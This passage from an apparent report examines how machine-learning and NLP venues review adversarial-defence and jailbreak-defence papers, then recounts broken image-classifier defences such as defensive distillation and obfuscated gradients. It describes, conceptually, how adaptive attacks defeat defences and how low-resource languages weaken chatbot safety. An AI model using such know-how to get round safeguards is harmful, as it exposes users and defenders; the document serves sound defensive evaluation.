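ICML and NeurIPS also have rules about the harm that research could do. Every ICML paper needs an impact statement, although ordinary technical papers can use two standard sentences from the call for papers. At NeurIPS, reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee over concerns such as safety and security. These procedures might stop a careless release of a dangerous tool, but they aren't designed to find out whether a defence works.

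### Code and extra experiments

The machine learning conferences have weaker rules on code than CCS and USENIX Security. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code, but reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still provide a reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the results, such as detailed instructions or access to a model. ICLR encourages authors to submit code and recommends a paragraph on reproducibility. ICML requires authors to support their claims with reproducible experiments, sound theory or both.

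Reviewers may not look at the code. ICLR doesn't require them to read the appendix or any supplementary material, and NeurIPS has a similar rule. ICLR also limits the main text of a submission to nine pages, so authors may well put the details of their attacks in an appendix, where a weak attack is much easier to miss.

The conferences differ in how much authors can improve their evidence during review. At ICLR, reviewers can ask for extra experiments if these are limited in scope and help to validate existing results, and authors can upload a revised paper during the discussion. An adaptive attack on the defence fits within these limits as long as it fails. If it succeeds, the authors have to withdraw or rewrite their main claim, which is a far bigger change than the ICLR guide is meant to cover. This gives authors an incentive to try a fairly weak attack.

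NeurIPS doesn't allow revisions during review. Authors can report new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review, but the recommendation is still based on the original submission. Reviewers who suggest an experiment should explain what question it would answer and remember that authors may not have the computing power to run it in time. An area chair tells authors which problems to concentrate on and which requests are unreasonable. For a defence paper, a good area chair could prioritise the request for an adaptive attack, while one from another field might dismiss it as just another experiment.

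### TMLR and the option of claiming less

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has narrower criteria. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a decision should depend on two questions: whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in findings that the authors communicate clearly. Reviewers can't reject a paper because the method isn't novel enough or doesn't beat the best previous result. On the review form, they answer yes or no to each question, explain the answer, and list the changes they want.

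When the evidence falls short, TMLR authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. Suppose authors say that their method "protects language models from jailbreaks" after testing it on five published attacks. A reviewer could ask for an adaptive attack. The authors could instead write that the method lowers the success rate of those five attacks, and that they don't know how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. The second claim is much less exciting, but it's true, and TMLR can publish it because the journal doesn't require significance. Conference reviewers might give the paper a lower significance score for the narrower claim.

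TMLR's criteria still depend on the reviewer's judgment. They contain no mention of threat models, and a reviewer who thinks five published attacks are enough will answer yes to the first question, whether the evidence supports the claims. Readers may also miss a qualification, especially when others cite the paper as proof that the method works.

TMLR is also a possible venue for the replications that USENIX Security stopped accepting. It can accept a systematic study of whether a published method still works in new conditions, if readers can learn something general from it. A careful re-test that finds a defence still works could qualify. NeurIPS also has a separate 2026 call for reproduction and replication studies.

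### How papers get their reviewers

If the written criteria are general, a lot depends on who applies them. The area label is only part of what decides that.

ICML reviewers list their areas of expertise and bid on submissions after seeing the abstracts. ICML also tells them to keep their expertise up to date and include only relevant papers, so that the software can match them to submissions more accurately. A paper on jailbreaks can therefore reach specialists whatever subject area it is submitted under.

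ICLR gives area chairs more say in choosing reviewers. In 2026, according to ICLR, the software assigned three reviewers to each paper. The area chair could replace up to two of them and had to add a fourth manually. An area chair who knows the field can choose someone whose job is breaking defences as the fourth reviewer.

Bids have had less influence in some years because a few reviewers abused them to help their friends. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the chairs relied less on bids that year and more on automatic matching. They thought this had probably introduced other kinds of noise, but considered the change worthwhile. They also warned that existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified" for fast-growing subjects such as large language models.

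The label seems to have its clearest effect on area chairs. For 2026, NeurIPS tried to make decisions more consistent within each subfield by giving each area chair papers from a single subject area and grouping area chairs under a senior area chair who shared that area. But NeurIPS has no subject area for safety. If the organisers followed the labels chosen at submission, an area chair for language models could have handled one jailbreak defence while an area chair for socio-technical research handled another. Even if the two papers had equally expert reviewers, their area chairs might have disagreed about whether a missing adaptive attack was enough to reject a paper.

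Many reviewers are also authors, under a system called *reciprocal reviewing*. For 2027, ICLR requires each submission to have at least one qualified author who registers to review three or more papers. An author on three or more submissions must review at least six. To qualify, a researcher must have published at one of a list of venues in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, general AI or robotics. The list includes no security conferences. It also omits SaTML and FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

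A team of security researchers who have published only at CCS and USENIX Security can submit to ICLR without supplying a reviewer, but each of them can have only one such paper. Submitting this way doesn't add them to the reviewer pool, even though they may be the people who would ask for an adaptive attack. The effect may be small, since many researchers who attack machine learning systems have also published at machine learning conferences, and ICLR invites suggestions for venues to add. ICML's examples of qualifying venues don't include a security conference either, but ICML says its list isn't exhaustive.

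ICLR also has a very large reviewer pool, with 18,054 people writing 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, an average of just over four each (ICLR, 2026). The much smaller NDSS committee averaged nearly 22 reviews per member in 2025, which gave members more chances to compare security papers and learn the committee's expectations. ICLR's organisers can't rely on 18,000 reviewers learning unwritten standards this way, so anything they want every reviewer to check probably needs to be in the instructions.

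### Are general criteria good enough?

General criteria suit conferences with such a wide range of work much better than detailed rules do. A compulsory threat model, for example, would be useless for a proof about optimisation. Detailed rules also go out of date. If ICLR had designed its rules around attacks on image classifiers, reviewers might have struggled to apply them to prompt injection. A question such as "does the paper support its claims?" still applies when new problems appear.

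Good reviewers can also derive specific demands from general criteria. ICLR's 2026 guide reproduces a model review of a paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The reviewer objects that the experiments used the same step size for every method, where step size controls how much the software changes after each experience. The new method may suit that step size better, so the reviewer concludes that "this is not a valid comparison". ICLR has no rule about step sizes, but the reviewer knew from experience that this choice can decide the result.

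That review also illustrates the weakness of general criteria. A reviewer who had never worked on reinforcement learning could have followed the same instructions and missed the problem. Likewise, reviewers will demand an adaptive attack on a proposed defence only if one of them knows to ask for it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 30% of potential reviewers for a defence paper would insist on an adaptive attack, and that the paper gets four reviewers at random. The chance that at least one insists is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If only 10% would insist, the chance falls to 34%, and if better matching raises the share to 60%, the chance rises to 97%. These percentages are invented, and one insistent reviewer may still be overruled. But the calculation suggests that two similar papers at the same conference could easily face different tests, and that better matching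 would help a lot.

Conference organisers could fix part of the problem by requiring authors who claim that a system resists attack to state what the attacker knows and to test an attack designed with that knowledge. The rule would not apply to other authors. NeurIPS already adjusts its criteria by contribution type, so it could do this without a separate review form. Some authors would test a weak attack and call it adaptive, but reviewers would at least have a reason to examine it. The drawbacks seem small compared with the benefits.

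### Public reviews as evidence

Machine learning conferences are much more open about their reviewing than security conferences. ICLR publishes the reviews of every submission, including rejected papers and papers withdrawn after the deadline. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers if their authors opt in. Since 2026, ICML has also published the original submission beside the final version of each accepted paper. Readers can therefore see whether a reviewer asked for an adaptive attack and whether the authors added one.

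ICLR also lets anyone with an account comment on a submission under their own name during the public discussion. A security researcher outside the reviewer pool can therefore point out, before the area chair makes a decision, that a defence looks easy to break. But someone has to notice the paper among thousands and be willing to criticise it publicly.

Researchers already use these records as data. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) analyses how scores changed after authors replied to their reviewers at ICLR 2024 and 2025. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether language models can recognise a sound research idea, using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Such a score could be misleading for a defence paper, because a 4 might mean that the reviewer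 checked the attacks carefully or that the reviewer never thought about attackers.

A similar study could test the effect of subject-area labels directly. Researchers could collect every ICLR defence paper from several years, record which reviews asked for an adaptive attack, and compare how often this happened in each subject area. They would also have to check which papers already included such an attack, because authors who expect the request may run one before they submit, which could make reviewers in their area seem less demanding than they are.

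The reviews would also have to be read sceptically, since a reviewer who asks for an adaptive attack may have missed the one in the appendix. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes a project in which 15 graduate students checked the reviews of 40 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2023. The students found that the submissions already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and that 15.2% of the weaknesses the reviewers listed were wrong or rested on a false premise.

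Readers can't tell from the final 2026 ICLR scores whether a new experiment changed a reviewer's mind. During the discussion, a malicious user scraped and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and some reviewers then came under pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored the scores from before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs.

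Even in a normal year, a higher score doesn't always mean that the authors have answered the objection. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical when they discussed the paper privately with the area chair.

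## Language-processing conferences and safety papers spread over several areas

NLP conferences also rely on general criteria, but unlike the machine learning conferences, they separate reviewing a paper from deciding whether to publish it. Authors first send their work to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service. The conferences that use it include ACL, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods in NLP.

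In the first step, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) sends each paper to reviewers, and an area chair summarises their opinions in a meta-review with a score. Authors can then revise the paper and resubmit it in a later cycle, or *commit* it, with its reviews, to a conference. In the second step, the conference decides which committed papers to accept. At ACL, senior area chairs and programme chairs base these decisions on the existing ARR reviews and meta-reviews.

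Authors do much of the selecting themselves. ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the conference proceedings, reports 12,148 submissions in the two main review cycles before the conference, but authors committed only 6,564 papers to it. ACL accepted 2,296 for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings, a companion publication. Together, these are about 68% of the committed papers but 37% of the submissions. Many authors presumably read their reviews and decided to wait or go elsewhere, so ARR's reviewers have a lot of influence even though they don't make the final decision.

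The two steps also let authors add a missing experiment. Authors who resubmit must answer every weakness the reviewers listed, either by changing the paper or by arguing back, and the paper returns to the same reviewers where possible. A reviewer who asked for an adaptive attack can therefore check whether the authors ran one. The authors can take months to do so, compared with the three weeks that NDSS allowed. But if their other scores are good enough, they can instead commit the paper unchanged and hope that the senior area chair doesn't object.

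### Two lists of subjects

ACL's 2026 call for papers lists 34 topics, including "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models). EMNLP put the same topic first on its 2025 list. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has its own call, which names 30 areas, none of them for safety, plus theme tracks for particular conferences. Authors must choose an area, and ARR uses the choice to help match the paper with an area chair and reviewers.

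This would be a serious mismatch if authors saw the same 30 areas when they submitted, but it isn't clear that they do. ACL Rolling Review's public preview of its submission form has a field for the most relevant area or track, but the preview doesn't list the options and looks old. The live form may well offer a safety area that is missing from the call, especially since two of the conferences that ARR serves treat safety as a topic. Safety papers may therefore have an area of their own, though an author who relies on ARR's call won't find one there.

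A conference can also sort papers again at the second step. In 2022, authors had to choose a track when they committed papers to ACL, because ARR had no tracks then. If a conference still does this, a senior area chair for safety could end up judging a jailbreak defence that reviewers from another area had assessed. A specialist might notice that nobody had tried an adaptive attack, but by then the authors couldn't run one without going back to ARR.

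ACL Rolling Review directs authors who need help with the choice to a list of keywords for each area. The list, in ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024), dates from April 2024, and its authors based it on one from ACL 2023. Keywords related to safety are scattered across it:

| Area | Keywords related to safety |
|---|---|
| Interpretability and Analysis of Models | Adversarial attacks, examples and training; robustness |
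| Language Modeling | Red teaming; security and privacy; robustness |
| Machine Learning for NLP | Adversarial training |
| NLP Applications | Security and privacy; hate speech; misinformation |
| Ethics, Bias, and Fairness | Evaluating and mitigating model bias; policy and governance |
| Dialogue and Interactive Systems | Bias and toxicity; factuality |
| Computational Social Science | Hate speech; misinformation; cultural bias |

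*Red teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, and *adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so it learns to resist them. The list doesn't include "safety", "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". "Alignment" appears once, in "word/phrase alignment", which means matching words in different texts.

Suppose a group trains a chatbot on known jailbreaks so that it will resist new ones. The group could reasonably submit its paper under interpretability, language modelling or machine learning. Interpretability reviewers might ask what changed inside the model, while language modelling reviewers might ask whether the chatbot had become less useful. Both are good questions, but answering them wouldn't show whether a determined attacker could still jailbreak the chatbot.

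Classifying adversarial attacks under interpretability makes sense for a lot of NLP research. If changing one word in a film review reverses a model's verdict, the model may be relying on a few words and ignoring the rest. Researchers can learn this without assuming an attacker. This diagnostic use of attacks also helps explain why NLP papers often count an attack as successful only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. A security reviewer might care much less about meaning, since a real attacker can send nonsense if it works.

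ARR has since added areas for clinical applications, language diversity, LLM agents, code models and symbolic reasoning. It said in 2024 that it might use the keywords to identify growing subjects that needed their own areas, and safety looks like an obvious candidate.

A paper submitted to the wrong area can still reach a specialist, as at ICML, because ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers to keep their listed papers up to date so that they receive relevant assignments.

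### Finding enough reviewers, and the right ones

ARR had 8,594 reviewers and 1,434 area chairs for 10,518 submissions in its January 2026 cycle. In May it received about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). Submissions had grown by 62% since January, reviewers by less than a quarter, and area chairs hardly at all. The average area chair went from handling about seven papers to twelve.

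In a letter to authors that June, ACL Rolling Review said it had lowered the qualification threshold for reviewers and given extra reviews to authors with several submissions, and admitted that this might make the reviews worse. These measures probably hurt safety papers more than most, because an inexperienced reviewer can see that a translation system has a low score but may not realise that a defence with a good score was tested only against weak attacks. Busy area chairs also have less time to find a specialist by hand.

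In October 2026, ARR changed its rules to review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors can guarantee a review by nominating a qualified person to serve as a reviewer or chair, and each nominee can support at most two submissions. Papers without a nominee enter a lottery for any remaining places, and ARR desk-rejects those not selected.

The new policy should help with the number of reviewers, but it does little about their expertise, because the nominated person doesn't have to work in the paper's area. If a hundred papers on jailbreaks each came with a nominated reviewer who was an expert on machine translation, ARR would have enough reviewers overall but no more people who know how to attack a defence.

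The nominated person must also vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference. This could catch careless work early, particularly if the person understands the subject. But authors can nominate a colleague from any qualifying field, who may be a poor judge of whether the authors attacked their own system hard enough.

Security researchers who are new to NLP may find the policy harder to satisfy than established NLP researchers do. They can nominate someone outside their team, and ARR has broadened its qualifications and plans a manual route for people with equivalent experience. That route could bring in reviewers who know about attacks, but ARR is still working out the details, so it's too early to tell whether it will.

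Outsiders will have trouble measuring the effect, because ARR keeps its reviews private. The preview of the submission form lets authors agree to share anonymised data such as scores and decisions, but not the text of reviews. Researchers could use this data to compare scores, but they couldn't count how many reviewers asked for an adaptive attack, which they could do at ICLR.

### What authors have to disclose

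ACL Rolling Review has required a limitations section since December 2023 and desk-rejects papers without one. The section doesn't count towards the page limit of eight pages for a long paper and four for a short one, so authors who tested their defence only on static attacks can say so without using any of those pages. Authors who run an adaptive attack have to report it in the main text, because the limitations section can't contain new methods, analysis or results.

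ARR also warns reviewers against treating limitations as weaknesses and against telling authors that they could do an extra experiment. Both are on its list of 17 common problems with reviews. Reviewers can paste their criticisms into a tool called REVAS, which checks for ten of the 17, including these two. The advice is sensible in general, since authors won't be honest about limitations if reviewers punish them for it, and almost any paper could have one more experiment.

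The lack of an adaptive attack in a defence paper, though, is merely a limitation if the paper makes a narrow claim, as it can at TMLR. If the paper claims that its filter makes a chatbot secure, the omission is a weakness. A reviewer who wants the attack would do well to explain which claim depends on it, since the request may otherwise look like just another experiment.

Authors must also complete the Responsible NLP checklist, a set of questions about how they did the research, including whether they used AI tools. ARR uses the answers in reviewing and can desk-reject a paper for incomplete or misleading ones. ACL resumed publishing the checklists of accepted papers in 2025, and researchers have studied how authors answer them. ARR's call doesn't mention threat models or adaptive attacks.

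Reviewers and area chairs can also refer a paper to an ethics committee, which had 171 reviewers for ACL 2026. Referrals rarely seem to end in rejection. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* describes one conference where the ethics reviewers found no problem with 13 papers, another 13 were withdrawn or desk-rejected, and none were rejected for ethical reasons. As at NeurIPS, a defence that doesn't work can easily pass an ethics review.

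Like the machine learning conferences, ARR encourages authors to submit code and data but doesn't require them, and reviewers don't have to read appendices. But the main text must include anything reviewers need to judge the paper's claims or technical correctness, and ARR can desk-reject papers that put this material in an appendix instead. A reviewer could reasonably apply this rule to the details of an attack.

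Chairs find it much easier to enforce rules about things they can check. During the final checks for ACL 2026, they rejected more than 100 already accepted papers for citing literature that doesn't exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and people confirmed which were fake. Checking whether authors made a serious attempt to break their own defence would take far more expertise.

### Attacks less than three months old

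ARR treats a paper that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline as *contemporaneous*, whether or not it has been peer reviewed. Authors don't have to compare their work with it in detail if that would require extra experiments or in-depth analysis. Without a rule like this, a reviewer could object to almost any paper by citing work released the week before, and groups with little computing power would suffer the most.

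The rule works well for comparisons between methods. If a new summarisation system appears in December, readers can still learn something useful about the system in a January submission from an older comparison. But a new attack can show that a defence doesn't work at all, and that matters to a reader who wants to use the defence whether the attack came out before or after the deadline.

The delay before publication makes this worse. Authors submitting to ACL in January 2026 didn't have to test their defence against an attack that appeared in mid-October 2025. By the time they presented the paper in July, the attack was almost nine months old. A few papers at the conference were reviewed in the May 2025 cycle, so their authors could have ignored an attack from late February 2025, which was more than 16 months old by the conference.

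Authors could deal with this by dating their claims. A paper might say that a filter stopped five attacks published before October 2025, and that the authors haven't tested later ones. This would take no extra work, and readers would know what to check. If authors resubmit in a later cycle, an attack they could skip the first time may no longer be contemporaneous, because the deadline is later.

Authors can design an adaptive attack without waiting for anyone else's paper, so the rule gives them no good reason to skip one. A reviewer can ask for one without expecting them to keep up with every new preprint.

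Other researchers can also publish a re-test later. ARR lists reproduction studies as a contribution type and welcomes negative results, including reports that a published result doesn't generalise or that a method works for the wrong reasons. Authors still have to explain why the result is interesting. Four pages is a good length for a careful re-test of one defence, and ARR may be one of the better places to send it now that USENIX Security has stopped accepting replications.

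### English as the default

NLP reviewers are more likely than most to ask which languages a researcher tested. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined which languages researchers studied in safety papers at ACL's conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", read nearly 300 papers, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. They recorded the languages and safety topic of each remaining paper. Pairs of annotators agreed well on samples of 20 papers.

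Yong and colleagues' yearly counts add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 that covered another language, either by itself or with others. Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. The gap grew in absolute terms, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, and Yong and colleagues describe it as growing. But the whole field also grew a lot, and English-only papers made up 76% of the total in 2023 and 77% in 2024, so it would be more accurate to say that the imbalance persisted.

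About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mention that they are about English. All the others name their languages. This matters because a developer who reads that a defence "protects language models" may use it in a product for Bengali speakers.

Yong and colleagues illustrated the danger by reanalysing published safety scores for several older models in up to ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 out of 100, compared with 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2. But ChatGPT scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, while PaLM-2's lowest score was 70.1. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. An attacker can choose the language, so the lowest score is a better measure of security than the average, just as the strongest of several attacks matters more than their mean.

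Workshops also published 25% of the papers on a single language other than English, compared with 17% of the English-only papers. Yong and colleagues think that such work may face a higher barrier at the main conferences, but they didn't have data on rejected papers, and authors may prefer a specialised workshop. Their search would also have missed papers whose abstracts discuss jailbreaks or toxicity without using the word "safe" or "safety".

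They suggest that organisers create theme tracks on multilingual safety and publish the language information that authors already enter when they submit. Publishing this information would take little work and would probably do more good, since a theme track may draw few papers. ACL's 2026 theme track, on explainability, attracted only 124 submissions, about 1% of the total.

### Attack papers without security's habits

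*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether NLP researchers who study attacks follow the ethical norms of computer security. The team collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive, by searching for "security" together with terms for particular kinds of attack. Sixty papers were from 2019 to 2023 and twenty were from 2024. By a rough estimate, the sample includes 35% of the relevant papers at the main ACL venues.

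Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. None reported *coordinated disclosure*, in which researchers warn a system's maker about a flaw before publishing it, to give the maker time to respond. There was no usable code for 36% of the papers, because none was released or the link was broken or led to an empty repository. English appeared in 97% of the papers, and only one paper dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan.

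The disclosure figure sounds worse than it probably is. Many researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or older public models such as BERT, so it wasn't always clear whom they should warn. Developers also can't fix a flaw in a trained model by changing a few lines of code. But some papers were about commercial models, including OpenAI's, and a warning would have made sense in those cases. The researchers may have sent one without mentioning it.

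Lent and colleagues compared NLP papers with what security researchers recommend, not with a matching sample of papers from security conferences, which might also fall short of those recommendations. Many of the 80 papers came out before ARR made its limitations section compulsory, and an ethics section is still optional. Some authors may have discussed risks in a checklist that readers never saw.

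Papers on adversarial attacks were the least likely to mention misuse, while papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, were the most likely. One would expect this if many NLP researchers think of adversarial attacks as a way to analyse models and of backdoors as sabotage.

Some researchers wrote that their defences were unlikely or even impossible to misuse. One defence paper, however, warned that attackers could study its method to get round it. This is the reasoning behind an adaptive attack, although the paper presented it as an ethical risk. A reviewer who read that warning could fairly ask whether the researchers had tried such an attack themselves.

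Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected developers 60 to 90 days before publication. They also want researchers to release code where appropriate, because busy defenders may not have time to rebuild an attack that criminals will rebuild anyway. With ARR's rule on contemporaneous work, a 90-day warning means an attack could exist for about six months before researchers proposing a new defence had to test it against the attack. That delay is reasonable because it gives developers time to respond, but it's another reason for researchers to design their own attacks.

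NLP researchers who work on minority languages increasingly seek consent from the communities that speak them, an ethical norm that security researchers rarely discuss. Security researchers usually don't ask permission to test software on their own machines. Someone who tests a chatbot's defences in Tibetan could protect Tibetan speakers, or could treat their language as just a convenient way to break the chatbot. Waiting for consent may leave the speakers exposed for longer, and Lent and colleagues don't offer a general rule for resolving this conflict.

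Neither study recorded whether defences were tested against adaptive attacks, so neither can settle whether NLP reviewers demand weaker evidence than security reviewers do. Lent and colleagues published their full list of papers and labelled each one as an attack, a defence or both. A follow-up study could start with the defences on that list and check how they were tested.

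## Image-classifier defences that passed review and were later broken

Researchers have several times re-tested image-classifier defences against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. Changing a few pixels can make a neural network classify a handwritten 7 as a 1, although a person still sees a 7.

Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Researchers limit how much the attacker may change each picture, then measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it.

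### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), presented at IEEE S&P 2016, introduced *defensive distillation*. The method trains two networks of the same size. The first learns from ordinary labels, then the second learns from the first one's probabilities, which carry more information than the labels. For example, the first network might give a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a "7" and a 40% probability of being a "1".

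The method depends on a number called the temperature, T. A network gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at a high temperature, then set the temperature back to 1 to classify new pictures. They expected a smoother model, whose answers would change less when someone altered a few pixels.

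The threat model was strong, since the attacker had access to the trained network. For 100 images from each dataset, the attacker tried to make the network mistake each image for each of the nine wrong classes, a total of 900 attempts per dataset. At a temperature of 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

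All these success rates came from one attack, which several of the same researchers had already described in another paper. Nobody had designed an attack on distillation itself. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) added a second existing attack, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% with distillation. The evidence was still limited to static attacks, which are not adapted to the defence.

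The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), two researchers at Berkeley, published a short rebuttal, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. With small changes to the original attack, they succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. They followed this with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which they presented at IEEE S&P 2017. Their three new attacks each succeeded 100% of the time against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

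Carlini and Wagner also explained why the first attack had failed. It relied on the *gradient*, a calculation of how the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A network trained at a temperature of 100 and used at 1 produces scores about 100 times larger than normal. Its probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack therefore had no information about which pixels to change, even though adversarial examples still existed.

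Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and presented this as a strength. Gradients that small could come from a very smooth model or from a rounding problem, and a single gradient-based attack couldn't distinguish the two.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), two of the inventors of defensive distillation, accepted that attackers could now evade it and named *gradient masking*, the loss of useful gradients, as one cause. They proposed a revised version and checked it for masking by also attacking it with examples built on substitute models. They called this evaluation, which used only MNIST, preliminary.

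The norm of testing defences with adaptive attacks largely grew out of this dispute. In their July 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner argued that stopping existing attacks was not enough. They advised designers to find out why an attack failed, and whether a defence would survive "attacks targeted at that specific defense". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, and broke them all. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. They presented this work at an ACM workshop on AI and security.

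### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

The next large re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and was published at ICML the same year. It covered all nine papers that claimed robustness against a *white-box* attacker, who has full access to the network, but offered no mathematical guarantee. It left out two defences with guarantees and one that claimed to stop only attackers without such access.

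Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called *obfuscated gradients*, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They found three types:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, for example because the defence converts smoothly varying pixel values into a few fixed levels.
- *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next, because the defence alters the picture or the network at random.
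- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to use, usually because the defence involves a very long chain of calculations.

A gradient-based attack is a bit like someone looking for the top of a hill in thick fog by always stepping uphill. If the hill has flat terraces, the walker stops on the first one. An observer who knows only that the walker failed might conclude that there is no hill. Similarly, researchers who run a standard attack on a defence with obfuscated gradients will see the attack fail and may conclude that the classifier is robust.

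Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each type and kept to each paper's own threat model. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. For four of them, they give directly comparable figures:

| Defence | What the original evaluation left out | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | A strong attack on the encoded pictures | 80% | 30% |
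| Input transformations (ImageNet) | A white-box attack that coped with the random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | An attack covering the whole range of random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | An attack on the whole system, including its clean-up step | 46% | 9% |

Two of these papers considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding, called the attack computationally impossible. "PixelDefend" cited the computation required and the vanishing gradients. Both were right that the obvious version of the attack would be difficult, but an attacker only has to find one version that works.

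The other three results were more mixed. A defence that randomly switches off parts of the network fell to 0% accuracy, but its authors had tested it only against a simple one-step attack. A detection method fell to 5%, though its authors said they hadn't intended it as a defence. Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative model, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, so it failed only partly.

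Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims in the last two papers, both of which used adversarial training. The better-known defence, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. That was much lower than the 80% originally claimed for thermometer encoding, but the figure was correct. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than one that used adversarial training alone, probably because it had trained against a weak attack.

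Reviewers could have spotted some of these problems without running any code. An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and any attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should eventually succeed every time. An attacker with full access to the model should also do better than one without. In the thermometer encoding results, however, examples built on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access, left it at 80%.

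Athalye and colleagues also defined adaptive attacks more strictly. The attacker designs the attack after the defence is final and is limited only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack.

### Was the threat model worth defending against?

All these re-tests accepted the usual rule that an attacker may make only small changes to a picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argued that researchers had given too little thought to which attackers would face such a limit. It proposed that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should provide at least one convincing example, even in rough outline, of a real situation in which those rules apply. It called such an example "the bare minimum".

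The small-change rule does suit some attackers. Papernot and colleagues mentioned someone who alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. If a clerk might also look at the cheque, the forger has good reason to keep the changes subtle. But someone who wants to get a banned photograph past an automatic filter can crop it, recolour it or add a border, and won't care that viewers notice.

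This criticism applies to the attack papers as much as to the defences. When a re-test under the small-change rule finds accuracy of 30% instead of the reported 80%, it shows that the original claim was wrong, but not that any real system was in danger. The rule is still useful for research because it is precise and makes results comparable. There is also little reason to trust a classifier with visible changes if it can't cope with invisible ones. But an author who meets a conference's demand for a threat model by copying the standard one may have learned nothing about real attackers.

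### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Nine researchers from both sides of these disputes wrote a common guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They included Nicolas Papernot, the lead author on defensive distillation, and Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had held up. They wrote for reviewers as well as for people who design defences. Their checklist includes the warning signs above, and they also ask authors to try an attack that doesn't need gradients, compare their results with earlier work, and confirm that an adaptive attack does better than any other.

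*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether this had made the defences better.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences, six from ICLR, four from ICML and three from NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a different idea, so if two looked likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't hide any they couldn't break. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below what each defence's authors had claimed.
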